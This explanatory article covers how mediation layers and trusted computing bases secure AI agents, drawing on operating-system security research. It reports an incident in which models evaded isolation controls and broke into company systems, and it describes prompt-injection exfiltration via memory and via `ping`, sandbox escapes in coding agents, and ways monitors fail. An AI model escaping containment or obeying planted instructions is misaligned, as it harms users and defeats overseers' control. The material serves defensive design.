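# Trusted mediation layers in AI agents: size, privilege and attack surface

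## What a mediation layer is and what it must guarantee

An AI agent consists of a language model and a set of software tools, which the model calls to carry out a task that a person has described in ordinary language. The model produces only text. Other software reads the text, identifies the requested action, and either performs it or declines to. The agent's mediation layer is the part of that software that passes, changes or refuses each request. It sits between the model and everything the agent can affect, such as files, mailboxes, networks and other programs.

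A mediation layer may be a few hundred lines of code that compare each request with a list of rules, or a large application that also holds the tools, the agent's memory and the passwords to the user's accounts. More code leaves more room for mistakes and takes longer to check, and more authority lets an attacker who exploits a mistake do more damage. Designers of operating systems have worked on both problems since about 1970, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from that work.

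### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by a loop in which a model acts for a user by repeatedly calling tools. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, and another program carries it out.

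Take an office assistant with four tools: it can read mail, read files, run code and send mail. An employee types a task: summarise this week's messages about the budget, check the totals against the spreadsheet, and send the result to Dana. The program that drives the loop, called the runtime, gives the model this text along with a description of each tool, meaning its name and the arguments it accepts. The model never receives the code of the tools. After some rounds of reading and calculating, it emits something like this:

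```json
{
  "id": "request_07",
  "name": "send_mail",
  "input": {
    "to": "dana",
    "subject": "Budget, week 14",
    "body": "The totals match except for travel..."
  }
}
```

In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the runtime parses the model's request, extracts the tool's name and arguments, and runs the matching function. It then adds the output, or an error message if the tool failed, to the conversation under the request's identifier and calls the model again with the longer conversation. The loop normally ends when the model's reply contains no tool request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, and there too the application executes the code.

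However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call after it has finished. A mediation layer inside the application can record such a call but cannot refuse it, so the developer must decide whether to allow these calls when enabling the tool.

### Why designers treat the model as untrusted

Suppose the assistant asks to send the payroll file to an address outside the firm. The cause may be prompt injection, in which the model followed text in a supplier's message that looked like an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's task, the mail and the tool results as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. The model may also have made an error, such as confusing two people called Dana. Or it may be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. In July 2026,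 for example, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal security evaluations and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

An investigator would care which of the three it was, but the check in front of the mail tool does not need to distinguish them, because the request looks the same in every case and should be refused. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities and security firms, builds on this point. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it, whatever the source of a forbidden action. This argument neither assumes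 nor rules out that a given model has hidden aims.

The paper rejects relying solely on models trained to resist manipulation. It grants that such training can cut successful attacks substantially, and that outside enforcement takes engineering effort and reduces speed and, to some extent, usefulness. Christodorescu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later paper, imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 95% in three hundred. Real attackers change their wording after each failure, so assuming independence probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. A second model that checks the first has the same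 weakness, because hostile text can mislead it too, but it may still be worth having if it is backed by a more predictable mechanism.

A model that can send harmful requests to the tools can also send harmful input to the mediation layer, a risk designers easily overlook. Every field in the request above passes through the layer's own parser. A file name may contain a path that leads out of the permitted folder. Running code is worse, since it lets the model execute programs on a machine that may also host the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the layer to an operating system, which has to survive any call that a hostile program makes to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly tells defenders to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself".

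The models in that incident ran with reduced safeguards, in a test where they were asked to break into software, so an office assistant is a much milder case. But firms often replace the model behind an assistant, and if the design already assumes the worse case, they don't need a new security argument each time.

### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

A security policy is the set of rules that a user, administrator or developer sets for actions and information flows. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of every component whose failure could break that policy, including any that no one meant to trust. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the component, whether or not it is trustworthy.

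For the office assistant, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes the host operating system, the sandbox that confines the code tool, the policy and the code that applies it. A tool belongs to the TCB only if enforcement depends on it, for example if the mail tool checks recipients itself. Whether the model belongs depends on the design. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the model has become a central part of the TCB in many AI systems. If only training stops the model from emailing out the payroll file, the firm is trusting the model. A mediation layer is a way to remove the model from the TCB.

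The reference monitor is the part of the TCB that permits or rejects each action. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs, whereas the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. A model with a code tool fits the panel's description of that user.

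Under Anderson's scheme, the monitor compares every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The list can take the form of a matrix, with whoever acts in the rows and whatever they act on in the columns. One for the office assistant might look like this:

| | Mailbox | Budget folder | Payroll folder | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
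| Model, working on the user's task | read | read | no access | send to colleagues |
| Programs that the code tool starts | no access | read | no access | no access |

Anderson then set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

The check must run every time. Anderson noted that if designers suspend it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. In the office assistant, the most likely violation is through the code tool. If the sandbox allows network connections, the model can write a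 short script that sends mail directly, without any mail request reaching the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds the same kind of failure in the OpenAI incident, where the restrictions covered direct connections to the internet but a shared internal service still offered an indirect one.

The mechanism must also be tamper-proof. It fails this requirement if its policy file is in a folder the assistant can write to. It also fails if the system later mistakes stored text for the user's own wishes, which is harder to spot. The position paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS application in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the application's memory feature without altering any code. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

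The last requirement is that the mechanism be small enough for reviewers to analyse and test completely. Anderson reasoned that because the system's security depends on this mechanism, someone has to establish that it works in all cases, which attack exercises cannot do. The "tiger teams" of the day, who tested systems by trying to break into them, had never failed. Anderson argued that if one had, the owners would have learned only that their system's security was unknown. His example of a system too large to analyse was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. It broke the other requirements too. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory check switched off, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it. Anderson set no maximum size, and a sensible limit depends on the reviewers' methods.

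Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism is to keep the design small and simple. Ordinary use will not reveal a mistake that opens a forbidden path, because normal users do not try such paths. Someone therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which is practical only with a small and simple design.

A monitor that meets all three requirements guarantees only that the agent's actions comply with the written policy. The matrix above lets the assistant write to any colleague, so if the employee wanted only Dana to see the summary, the monitor would still let the assistant send it to the whole department. The developer of an Android application knows what the application is for and can fix its permissions in advance. This is harder for an agent, because the user describes its task in a sentence and may change it in the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats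 translating such sentences into correct formal rules as an open research problem. An access matrix also does not control where the contents of a message go once the model has read it. That requires information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go.

### Size and privilege

Economy of mechanism limits how much code must be trusted. Saltzer and Schroeder also propose least privilege, which restricts what that code can do. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Auditors also have fewer programs to examine when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege.

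A small program with no bugs can still leak secrets if it has too much authority, as the case of `ping` shows. `ping` is a small utility that tests whether another machine on a network answers. The coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let `ping` run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which malicious instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to `ping` inside the name of a machine to contact. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. A reviewer could have read every line of `ping`, found no bug, and missed the leak, because the leak came from `ping`'s authority to reach any address on the internet in a system that was supposed to restrict such access.

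An Android game, by contrast, may contain far more code than `ping`, most of which no security reviewer will ever read. But Android keeps the game out of other applications' files, so a flaw in it exposes its own data and whatever else the user has allowed it to access.

Roughly, size affects how likely an exploitable flaw is and how much work an audit takes, while privilege determines what an attacker gains from the flaw. Code that cannot break the policy lies outside the TCB however long it is, so nobody has to verify it to vouch for the policy. Taking a privilege away from a program can therefore shrink the TCB without deleting any code. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A high line count in a mediation layer seems best treated the same way, as a reason to review carefully what the extra code can do.

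Operating system designers call this the choice between a microkernel and a monolithic kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In a monolithic kernel, the file systems, network code and device drivers all run with that control. A microkernel does little more than separate memory, schedule running programs and pass messages between them, and it leaves the rest to ordinary programs outside the kernel. MINIX 3, a microkernel, has about 12,000 lines of code, while large monolithic kernels have millions. Judging whether microkernels are safer in practice requires evidence about real flaws.

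The designer of a mediation layer can likewise put tools, memory and scheduling inside the trusted program or outside it. Moving them out helps only if they also lose some authority. Certain device drivers can direct their hardware to write anywhere in the computer's memory, and unless other hardware prevents this, such a driver stays in the TCB even when it runs as an ordinary program outside a microkernel. The same could happen with the office assistant's mail tool if a developer moves it into a separate process but lets it keep the password to the whole mailbox. The trusted core would be shorter and easier to read, but an attacker who took over the mail tool would still get the whole mailbox.

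## Listing and measuring everything that must be trusted

An agent's trusted computing base (TCB) usually includes programs that the agent's developer did not write. An inventory that starts from the project's own source code will miss them, so it is better to start from what needs protecting and work back towards the model.

### The inventory procedure

The first step is to list the protected resources. The office assistant's access matrix already contains the mailbox, the budget folder, the payroll folder and outgoing mail. The list should also include the mail password, the policy file, the record of what the employee has approved, the assistant's memory and the log. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a permission checker for agents. They count the checker's own settings and stored state as protected resources, along with any memory that can influence later sessions.

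The second step is to trace every path from the model to each resource. The file tool is one path to the payroll folder, and the code tool is another if its sandbox leaks. If someone in accounts once emailed the payroll file to the employee, the assistant can also read that copy through the mailbox tool, which it is allowed to use. This last path requires no component to fail, so the remedy is a better policy.

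Some paths run through programs that act later. Suppose the code tool saves its results in a folder on the employee's computer, and the employee opens them in a spreadsheet program that runs macros. A macro written by the model would then run with all the employee's access. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports paths of this kind in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cursor's sandbox let the agent alter a copy of the Python interpreter inside the project folder. An extension outside the sandbox then ran that copy while looking for installed versions of Python. In three of the four products, the agent could also reach Docker, a background program with broad control of the machine, and have it do work that the sandbox forbade.

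The third step is to take each component on a path, and each one that can alter a component on a path, and ask whether the policy would break if it did the worst thing its authority allows. If so, it belongs to the TCB. The designer then asks the same about whatever that component relies on, and stops at the hardware or at something the firm has decided to accept. For the office assistant, the result might look like this:

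| Component | A failure that would break the policy |
|---|---|
| Runtime and request parser | Treats a path into the payroll folder as a path into the budget folder |
| Policy file, and anyone who can edit it | Gains a line that permits the payroll folder |
| Language runtime and libraries | A poisoned library reads the mail password from memory |
| Code sandbox and host kernel | A script gets out and opens the payroll folder |
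| Mail server | A staff address forwards messages to someone outside the firm |
| Spreadsheet program | Runs a macro that the model wrote |
| Employee who approves unusual messages | Approves the wrong recipient |
| Second model that judges requests | Lets a forbidden request through |

It helps to record each component's version, its authority and who can change it. The table omits the model because the other components are supposed to uphold the policy no matter what the model requests.

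### A published trust list, and what it leaves out

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research runtime for agents that can write new tools for themselves, and declares its TCB. The TCB includes the runtime's managers, the code that assembles them and the parties that issue permissions. It also includes the adapters that reach outside resources, the policies registered for them, and any add-on modules that the operator has accepted. The Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system are also on the list, as are the human operator when approving a request and any administrator with direct access to the database, who could alter the records.

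Optional features enlarge the list. When the operator turns on Agent libOS's graphical interface, the TCB grows to include Electron (a framework for building desktop applications on top of a web browser) and its dependencies. Add-on modules are Python code that the host loads at start-up. Registering one gives agents no new permissions, but any flaw in it becomes a flaw in the trusted program. A tool server started as a local program runs under the host's account, even if the operator intended it for a limited job.

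Zhang excludes the model's output, the files it reads and the tools it writes from the list of trusted components. The list does not mention Deno, the program in which Agent libOS runs those tools. Zhang describes the restrictions on the generated code as defence in depth, and does not claim to have proved that they confine it. A script that broke out of Deno would presumably have the host account's authority, so a reviewer applying the test above would probably add Deno to the list.

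Other declared lists contain parts that are easy to overlook. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, includes the channel that distinguishes text the user typed from text they pasted, and the code that displays text on the screen. The display code matters because a person approving a request can judge only what the screen shows. *AGATE* relies on the surrounding agent program to intercept each tool call and deliver genuine approvals. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave most of that program outside their TCB, but point out that they still depend on it.

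Shared services also belong on the list. For example, an internal service gave OpenAI's models an indirect route to the internet. If a container isolates the agent, the host kernel belongs on the list too, because a container is a confined group of processes that shares the host's kernel. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* reports a working exploit that let a local user gain higher privileges on Linux and became public before the developers had a fix.

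A model that writes the policy or judges requests is also part of the TCB. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent defences that use a model for one of these tasks, running each defence three times on the same questions. Any two runs of the same defence agreed on only about 91% to 98% of the verdicts, so allowing a request once doesn't guarantee that the defence will allow it again.

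Sources disagree about whether the agent's own model belongs in the TCB. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the TCB but also calls the model an untrusted code generator. Both can be right, for different policies. The rule against reading the payroll folder can hold however the model behaves. A rule that the summary must report the budget totals correctly depends on the model, even with a check in front of the mail tool. An inventory of trusted components is therefore meaningful only for a specific policy.

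### Counting lines and dependencies

Lines of code are the easiest thing to measure once the list exists. NanoClaw and OpenClaw are open-source personal assistants that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging applications. NanoClaw's developers promote it as the smaller and safer of the two, and publish this comparison (the ratios are added here):

| | NanoClaw | OpenClaw | Ratio |
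|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of runtime TypeScript | about 29,300 | 434,453 | 14.8 |
| Runtime TypeScript files | 200 | 3,680 | 18.4 |
| Direct runtime dependencies | 12 | 70 | 5.8 |
| Manual configuration files | 0 | 53 | |

The line counts cover only the projects' own TypeScript. NanoClaw also needs Node.js to run its host program and Docker to confine its agents, and by default it uses a separate vault that adds passwords to outgoing requests. All three belong in its TCB but are not counted in the 29,300 lines. Users add messaging channels as they need them, so a working installation is larger than the core.

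Developers also choose what to count. The README of *nanobot*, another small assistant, advertises about 4,000 lines of "core agent" code and includes instructions for running a script that reproduces the count. The number is easy to check, but its developers still decided what was core. The same problem affects much larger programs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) put Linux above 40 million lines in early 2025. *The Linux Kernel Tree About To Hit 40 Million Lines* (Teo, 2026), a post to the kernel's mailing list, forwarded an article that still had it approaching 40 million in April 2026.

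The dependency figures count only the packages each project requests directly. Those packages bring in others, which may be why VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* reports hundreds of dependencies for OpenClaw. A library normally runs with all the authority of the program that loads it, so anyone who can publish a new version can use that authority. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used networking library, and released a malicious version. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that this version affected OpenClaw installations. Small projects are also exposed, though on a smaller scale. According to OSS Insight's *The OpenClaw Forks Wave 2026*, the developers of one small Python agent removed the litellm library after a warning that someone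 had poisoned it.

### Adding the shared kernel

Both assistants depend on the kernel of the machine they run on. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports about 43.2 million lines in an early version of that kernel, checked with four counting tools. Adding the same kernel to both sides greatly changes the ratio. In the table below, the first and last rows use the published counts, and the two middle rows are hypothetical.

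| Kernel lines added to each side | OpenClaw's total divided by NanoClaw's |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8 |
| 200,000 | 2.8 |
| 2 million | 1.2 |
| 43.2 million | 1.01 |

The last row overstates how much kernel code must be trusted, since no single machine runs most of those lines. Tom's Hardware notes that about 4.5 million lines support particular processor families, and less than half a million of these are for the x86 processors in most PCs. The article that Teo forwarded puts the driver code for AMD's hardware alone above 6 million lines. A script inside a container can run only the kernel code that it can reach through the system calls the container permits. The useful number is therefore the amount of reachable code, which is the code an attacker's input can cause to run. It is smaller than 43.2 million lines, but it varies with the container's settings and can't be found by counting lines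 alone.

Reachability matters inside the assistants too. If a firm never enables the adapter for a messaging service, and no request can load it, the adapter adds to the line count but not to the attack surface. A 50-line parser that handles every incoming message deserves more attention than that adapter.

The shrinking ratio is also no argument against small designs. OpenClaw still has about 405,000 more lines than NanoClaw in every row, and any flaws in those lines add to the kernel's. An attacker may need a kernel flaw to get out of a NanoClaw container, but when an assistant runs directly on the host and relies on its own checks, a mistake in those checks may be enough.

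### Measuring interfaces and authority

Published flaws give some idea of where reachable code is. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 security advisories (public notices of flaws) by the part of OpenClaw they concerned. Two thirds concerned just three parts: the network interface of the central gateway (121), the inputs from messaging channels (119), and the component that decides which commands may run (77). Researchers tend to look first where outside input arrives, so the true distribution may be more even.

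*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface as the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools visible to the model. This counts a tool for transferring money the same as one for changing a calendar entry, so the paper also reports a version weighted by risk.

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing built weights into a general attack surface metric for software. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, consider three kinds of resource: methods (functions through which data enters or leaves the program), channels such as network connections, and stored data that an attacker can read or write. Each resource gets a number *d* for the damage an attacker could do with it, and a number *e* for the effort of gaining the access needed to use it. The measure has three parts:

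attack surface = ⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

The sums run over the methods *m*, the channels *c* and the data items *i*. In the office assistant, a message parser with access to the whole mailbox might have *d* = 5. Anyone can send mail, so *e* = 1 and the parser contributes 5. A policy editor may also have *d* = 5, but if only an administrator can open it, *e* might be 5, and the editor would contribute 1.

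Manadhata and colleagues tried the metric on two mail servers of nearly equal length, Courier with about 33,000 lines and Cyrus with about 34,000. All of Cyrus's methods run under a special account, which the researchers gave a damage value of 4. The 75 methods that an attacker can use without a real login contribute 4 each, the 35 that need a login contribute 4/3 each, and the 37 that need an administrator contribute 1 each, for a total of about 384. The researchers report 522 for Courier, some of whose methods run with full control of the machine. The counts and weights they print for Courier add up to about 474, but Cyrus still has the smaller surface on methods. Cyrus has the larger surface on channels, 3.25 against 2.25. Neither server is smaller on both measures, so the buyer has to decide whether methods or channels matter more.

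The weights are a matter of judgement, and they sometimes determine which program has the larger attack surface. Manadhata and colleagues also compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, while varying the gaps between successive weights. With a small gap between damage values and a large one between effort values, Wu-FTPD had the larger surface, at 444.6 against 349.7. With a large damage gap and a moderate effort gap, ProFTPD's was larger, at 1785.3 against 1672.1. The method also undercounts, because their tools could not find every indirect route by which data enters a program. It ignores side channels, such as timing that leaks secrets, and does not measure code quality. It is best for comparing similar programs, or two versions of one program, with the same weights.

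For an agent, the authority that matters most is often the set of requests its mediation layer would permit. Sharma and colleagues measure this by offering a defence requests that the agent never made. They use AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks with planted attacks. In one task the user asks the agent to update a standing rent payment, and the attacker wants it to redirect a different standing payment to another account. Both requests use the same tool, so a rule that goes only by the tool's name must allow both or refuse both. Sharma and colleagues compute

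over-privilege leakage = total harm weight of the unneeded requests allowed ÷ total harm weight of the unneeded requests offered

The weights run from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. A list that permits the right tools with any arguments scored 0.355, while one written from the answer key, with exact arguments, scored 0.002. The five real defences scored between these two, most near 0.1, with Claude Code's automatic approval mode highest at 0.301. A defence can score zero by refusing everything, so the score should be reported with the share of necessary requests that the defence allows.

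AgentDojo's success tests confirmed only 27% of the labels for which requests a task needs, and fixed rules supplied the rest. Most of the defences also scored too close together to rank reliably. The score covers only requests that go through the defence, so the inventory has to record the authority each tool holds, such as the mail password.

### A rough estimate of reachable flaws

A simple product shows how size and reachability combine:

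expected reachable flaws = flaw density × lines of code × reachable share

The inputs in this example are guesses, chosen to show the arithmetic. It assumes that both assistants have one exploitable flaw per 1,000 lines, and that attackers can reach 60% of NanoClaw's code but only 20% of OpenClaw's, because a small core contains less optional code. Attackers could then reach about 18 flaws in NanoClaw (29.3 × 0.6) and 87 in OpenClaw (434.5 × 0.2). OpenClaw has 15 times the code but only 5 times the reachable flaws. If attackers could reach the same share of both codebases, it would have 15 times as many.

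Published advisories suggest that the guess for OpenClaw is far too low. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026, about seven times the estimate. Even if attackers could reach every line, that would be about 1.4 flaws per 1,000 lines. Advisories are an imperfect count of flaws because several can stem from one mistake, the code changed during those months, and undiscovered flaws have no advisories. The same density would give NanoClaw about 41 flaws, but there is little reason to think the two projects share a density, since they have different authors and have received different amounts of outside scrutiny.

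The product also leaves out how much authority each program has, so a flaw in the program that holds the mail password counts the same as a flaw in one that can only read the budget folder.

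## What operating systems show about small trusted cores

Researchers have used the long public records of flaws in operating systems, browsers and login servers to study how code size and authority affect security. The evidence mostly favours small trusted cores, but much of it comes from people who build them, and some of the best-known figures describe a hypothetical system.

### What stays in a microkernel

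*On µ-Kernel Construction* (Liedtke, 1995) gives a rule, the minimality principle, for deciding which functions must stay in a microkernel and which can move out to ordinary programs, called servers. A function may stay in the kernel only if moving it out, so that different programs could supply competing versions, would prevent the system from doing its job. Speed does not justify keeping a function in the kernel. Liedtke conceded that nobody can prove a kernel minimal, because there is no agreed measure.

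Liedtke requires that a programmer be able to write a subsystem that no other subsystem can disturb, and that other programs be able to reach it over a channel that no third party can corrupt or overhear. To meet these requirements, the kernel has to control address spaces, the regions of memory that each program may use. A program can share or give away only memory it already holds. The kernel also has to manage threads (the activities running inside those spaces), carry messages between them, and supply unique identifiers so that the receiver of a message knows who sent it.

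File systems, device drivers and the choice of which program gets how much memory can all move out.

### Would a microkernel have stopped Linux's worst flaws?

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined all 115 Linux flaws rated critical in the public CVE catalogue as of late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a different operating system. A critical flaw scores at least 9 out of 10 on a scale that combines ease of attack with damage. They compared Linux with a hypothetical system that had all of its functions, built from separate servers on the seL4 microkernel. They assumed this system ran a bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the screen. They counted a flaw as eliminated if an attacker who exploited it could not read or alter the application's data or stop the application from working.

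Three flaws had too little information to classify. The other 112 came out like this:

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the split into servers | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

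One of the eliminated flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. An attacker could send a malformed packet that made the driver copy too much data into memory, and because Linux runs the driver inside the kernel, the attacker might take over the machine. If the driver ran as a separate server, it could communicate with the Wi-Fi server and do little else. A flaw in the file system is harder to contain because the application keeps its files there. The application could encrypt them, but an attacker could still crash the file system.

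Two of the researchers scored each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They do not report how often the two scorers disagreed. No outsider took part, and one of the three, Heiser, is a creator of seL4. The scoring also left room for judgement. For example, the paper's text rates the file-system flaw as a loss of availability only, while its full list adds confidentiality and integrity.

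A more serious weakness is that the comparison counts Linux's recorded flaws but assumes the replacement has none. Real servers would have bugs, and so would the code connecting them. The researchers also assumed that the application protects itself against compromised servers, for example by encrypting and signing its network traffic, which they call a best case. Some of their other assumptions work against the microkernel. They gave every flaw its worst plausible effect, and they required the screen to stay safe even though many programs do not need one.

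The paper's headline figure is that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. This includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter data, on the grounds that the attacker would no longer control the whole machine. According to the paper's list, 16 of those 43 could expose confidential data, and an owner whose files had leaked might not care that the kernel was still secure. The 40% in the first two rows is a more robust result. The researchers estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which reflects the small number of flaws but not errors of judgement.

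In his blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), Heiser called the monolithic design "fundamentally and irreparably broken from the security standpoint". The study supports the narrower conclusion that, for many known Linux flaws, running the faulty code with less authority would have limited the damage.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

Twelve of the flaws in the table disappear only if the kernel is correct. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code was correct under stated assumptions. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel call should do, a more detailed executable version, and the C code. They then proved that each later version refines the one before it, meaning that it can do only what the earlier version allows.

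Suppose a state *s* of the C program corresponds to a state σ of the specification. If the program can move from *s* to *s′*, the specification must allow a move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to *s′*. The team proved this for every kernel operation, and a computer checked each step.

The proof holds no matter which programs run on the kernel, including malicious ones. No call can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or subvert it with malformed arguments. A designer would want the same guarantee for the parser in a mediation layer.

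The proof does not show that the specification matches what users want. The 2009 version also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes later proofs that remove the compiler from the TCB and show that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. The verification still covers only a single processor core, does not rule out timing leaks and depends on the hardware working as specified.

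Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 9 spent on reusable tools and methods and 11 on seL4 itself, and ran to 200,000 lines. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects, and verifying the C code uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, some serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a simple new call and repaired the proof in less than a week. But adding a new kind of single-use access token, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the proof, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

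Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes four times the work. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* equal, independent parts would ideally reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Ten parts would take a tenth of the work, although real parts need extra specification for their interfaces. These figures come from proofs that people wrote largely by hand, and AI is now reducing that effort.

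A small kernel without such a proof can still fail. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels.

### Splitting a program without replacing the kernel

A developer can often take authority away from risky code without changing the operating system. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, used to run with full control of the machine throughout each connection, so a single bug in its network code could give an attacker the same control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it into two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an account with no special rights and can access only an empty directory. For privileged operations, such as checking a password, it sends a request to a second process, the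 monitor, which validates the request before acting on it.

The monitor never gives the child the server's private key. Instead, the child sends the data to be signed and gets back a signature. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if the child sends one that is not allowed at that stage.

Splitting OpenSSH added about 3,000 lines for the monitor and its supporting code, an increase of 7%. Yet of the roughly 26,000 lines that the researchers classified, including libraries, only a third still ran with special privilege. The researchers examined five known flaws and found that the split contained the damage from each. One was in zlib, an outside compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. Others were discovered only after the researchers had built the split version,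 which makes them better evidence than flaws the designers already knew about. OpenSSH's README now describes the separation as mandatory.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a similar split in a much larger program. Chromium's rendering engine, which parses web pages and runs their scripts, works inside a sandbox. A privileged part called the browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen. It sends website icons to the sandbox for decoding because decoders have often had flaws.

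The researchers took a year of flaws from Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and worked out which part of Chromium would have contained each one. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the sandboxed engine, 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and 5 did not fit either part. This is another hypothetical comparison by people who worked on the design. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) themselves cautioned on the Chromium Blog that counting vulnerabilities is not an ideal way to measure security.

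Chromium's trusted part, the browser kernel, was large, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with a million in the rendering engine. The security gain came from taking authority away from the code most likely to fail.

The sandbox was also meant to protect only the user's files and the rest of the machine, so an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website. Before the first release, the team found a bug in Chromium that let a web page load content it should not have been able to reach. The browser kernel refused requests for files on the user's disk, but it fetched content from other websites because ordinary pages routinely make such requests.

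### The costs of splitting a system

Critics of microkernels have long objected that passing messages between processes is slow. In 1993, Chen and Bershad reported that programs ran less efficiently on Mach, an early microkernel, than on Ultrix, a monolithic system. Liedtke traced most of the difference to Mach's heavy use of the processor's cache. On the same type of processor, a one-way message took 5,750 cycles in Mach and 250 in L3, Liedtke's microkernel.

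Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997), in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, ran Linux on top of L4, the successor to L3, and found that it was typically 5% to 10% slower than ordinary Linux. Molnar (1997), in *[flame] Re: Benchmarks*, a post to the Linux kernel mailing list, called the paper "largely misleading" and likened L4 to a library that passes on system calls. An important limit of the experiment was that Linux still ran as one large server, so the result did not include any slowdown from dividing it into many.

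Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated that cost for a busy system making 61,000 system calls a second. With two round trips per call and 1,000 cycles per trip, switching between processes would take 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of a 3 GHz processor core. This calculation covers only the switching. In measurements of OpenSSH, logging in with compression took 0.775 seconds before the split and 0.777 after, a difference smaller than the measurement error.

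Splitting also moves complexity into the interactions between the parts. When a user logs in to OpenSSH, the child has to hand over its entire state, including half-finished compression data, a step Provos and colleagues call "messy". A compromised child can also try to attack the monitor through every kind of message the monitor accepts. In Chromium, 8 of the 11 code-execution flaws assigned to the browser kernel came from poorly checked inputs to system calls, and more sandboxing would probably not have helped. seL4 leaves even more work to its users because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. Heiser acknowledges that most successful products built on seL4 involved its creators or several graduates of their university.

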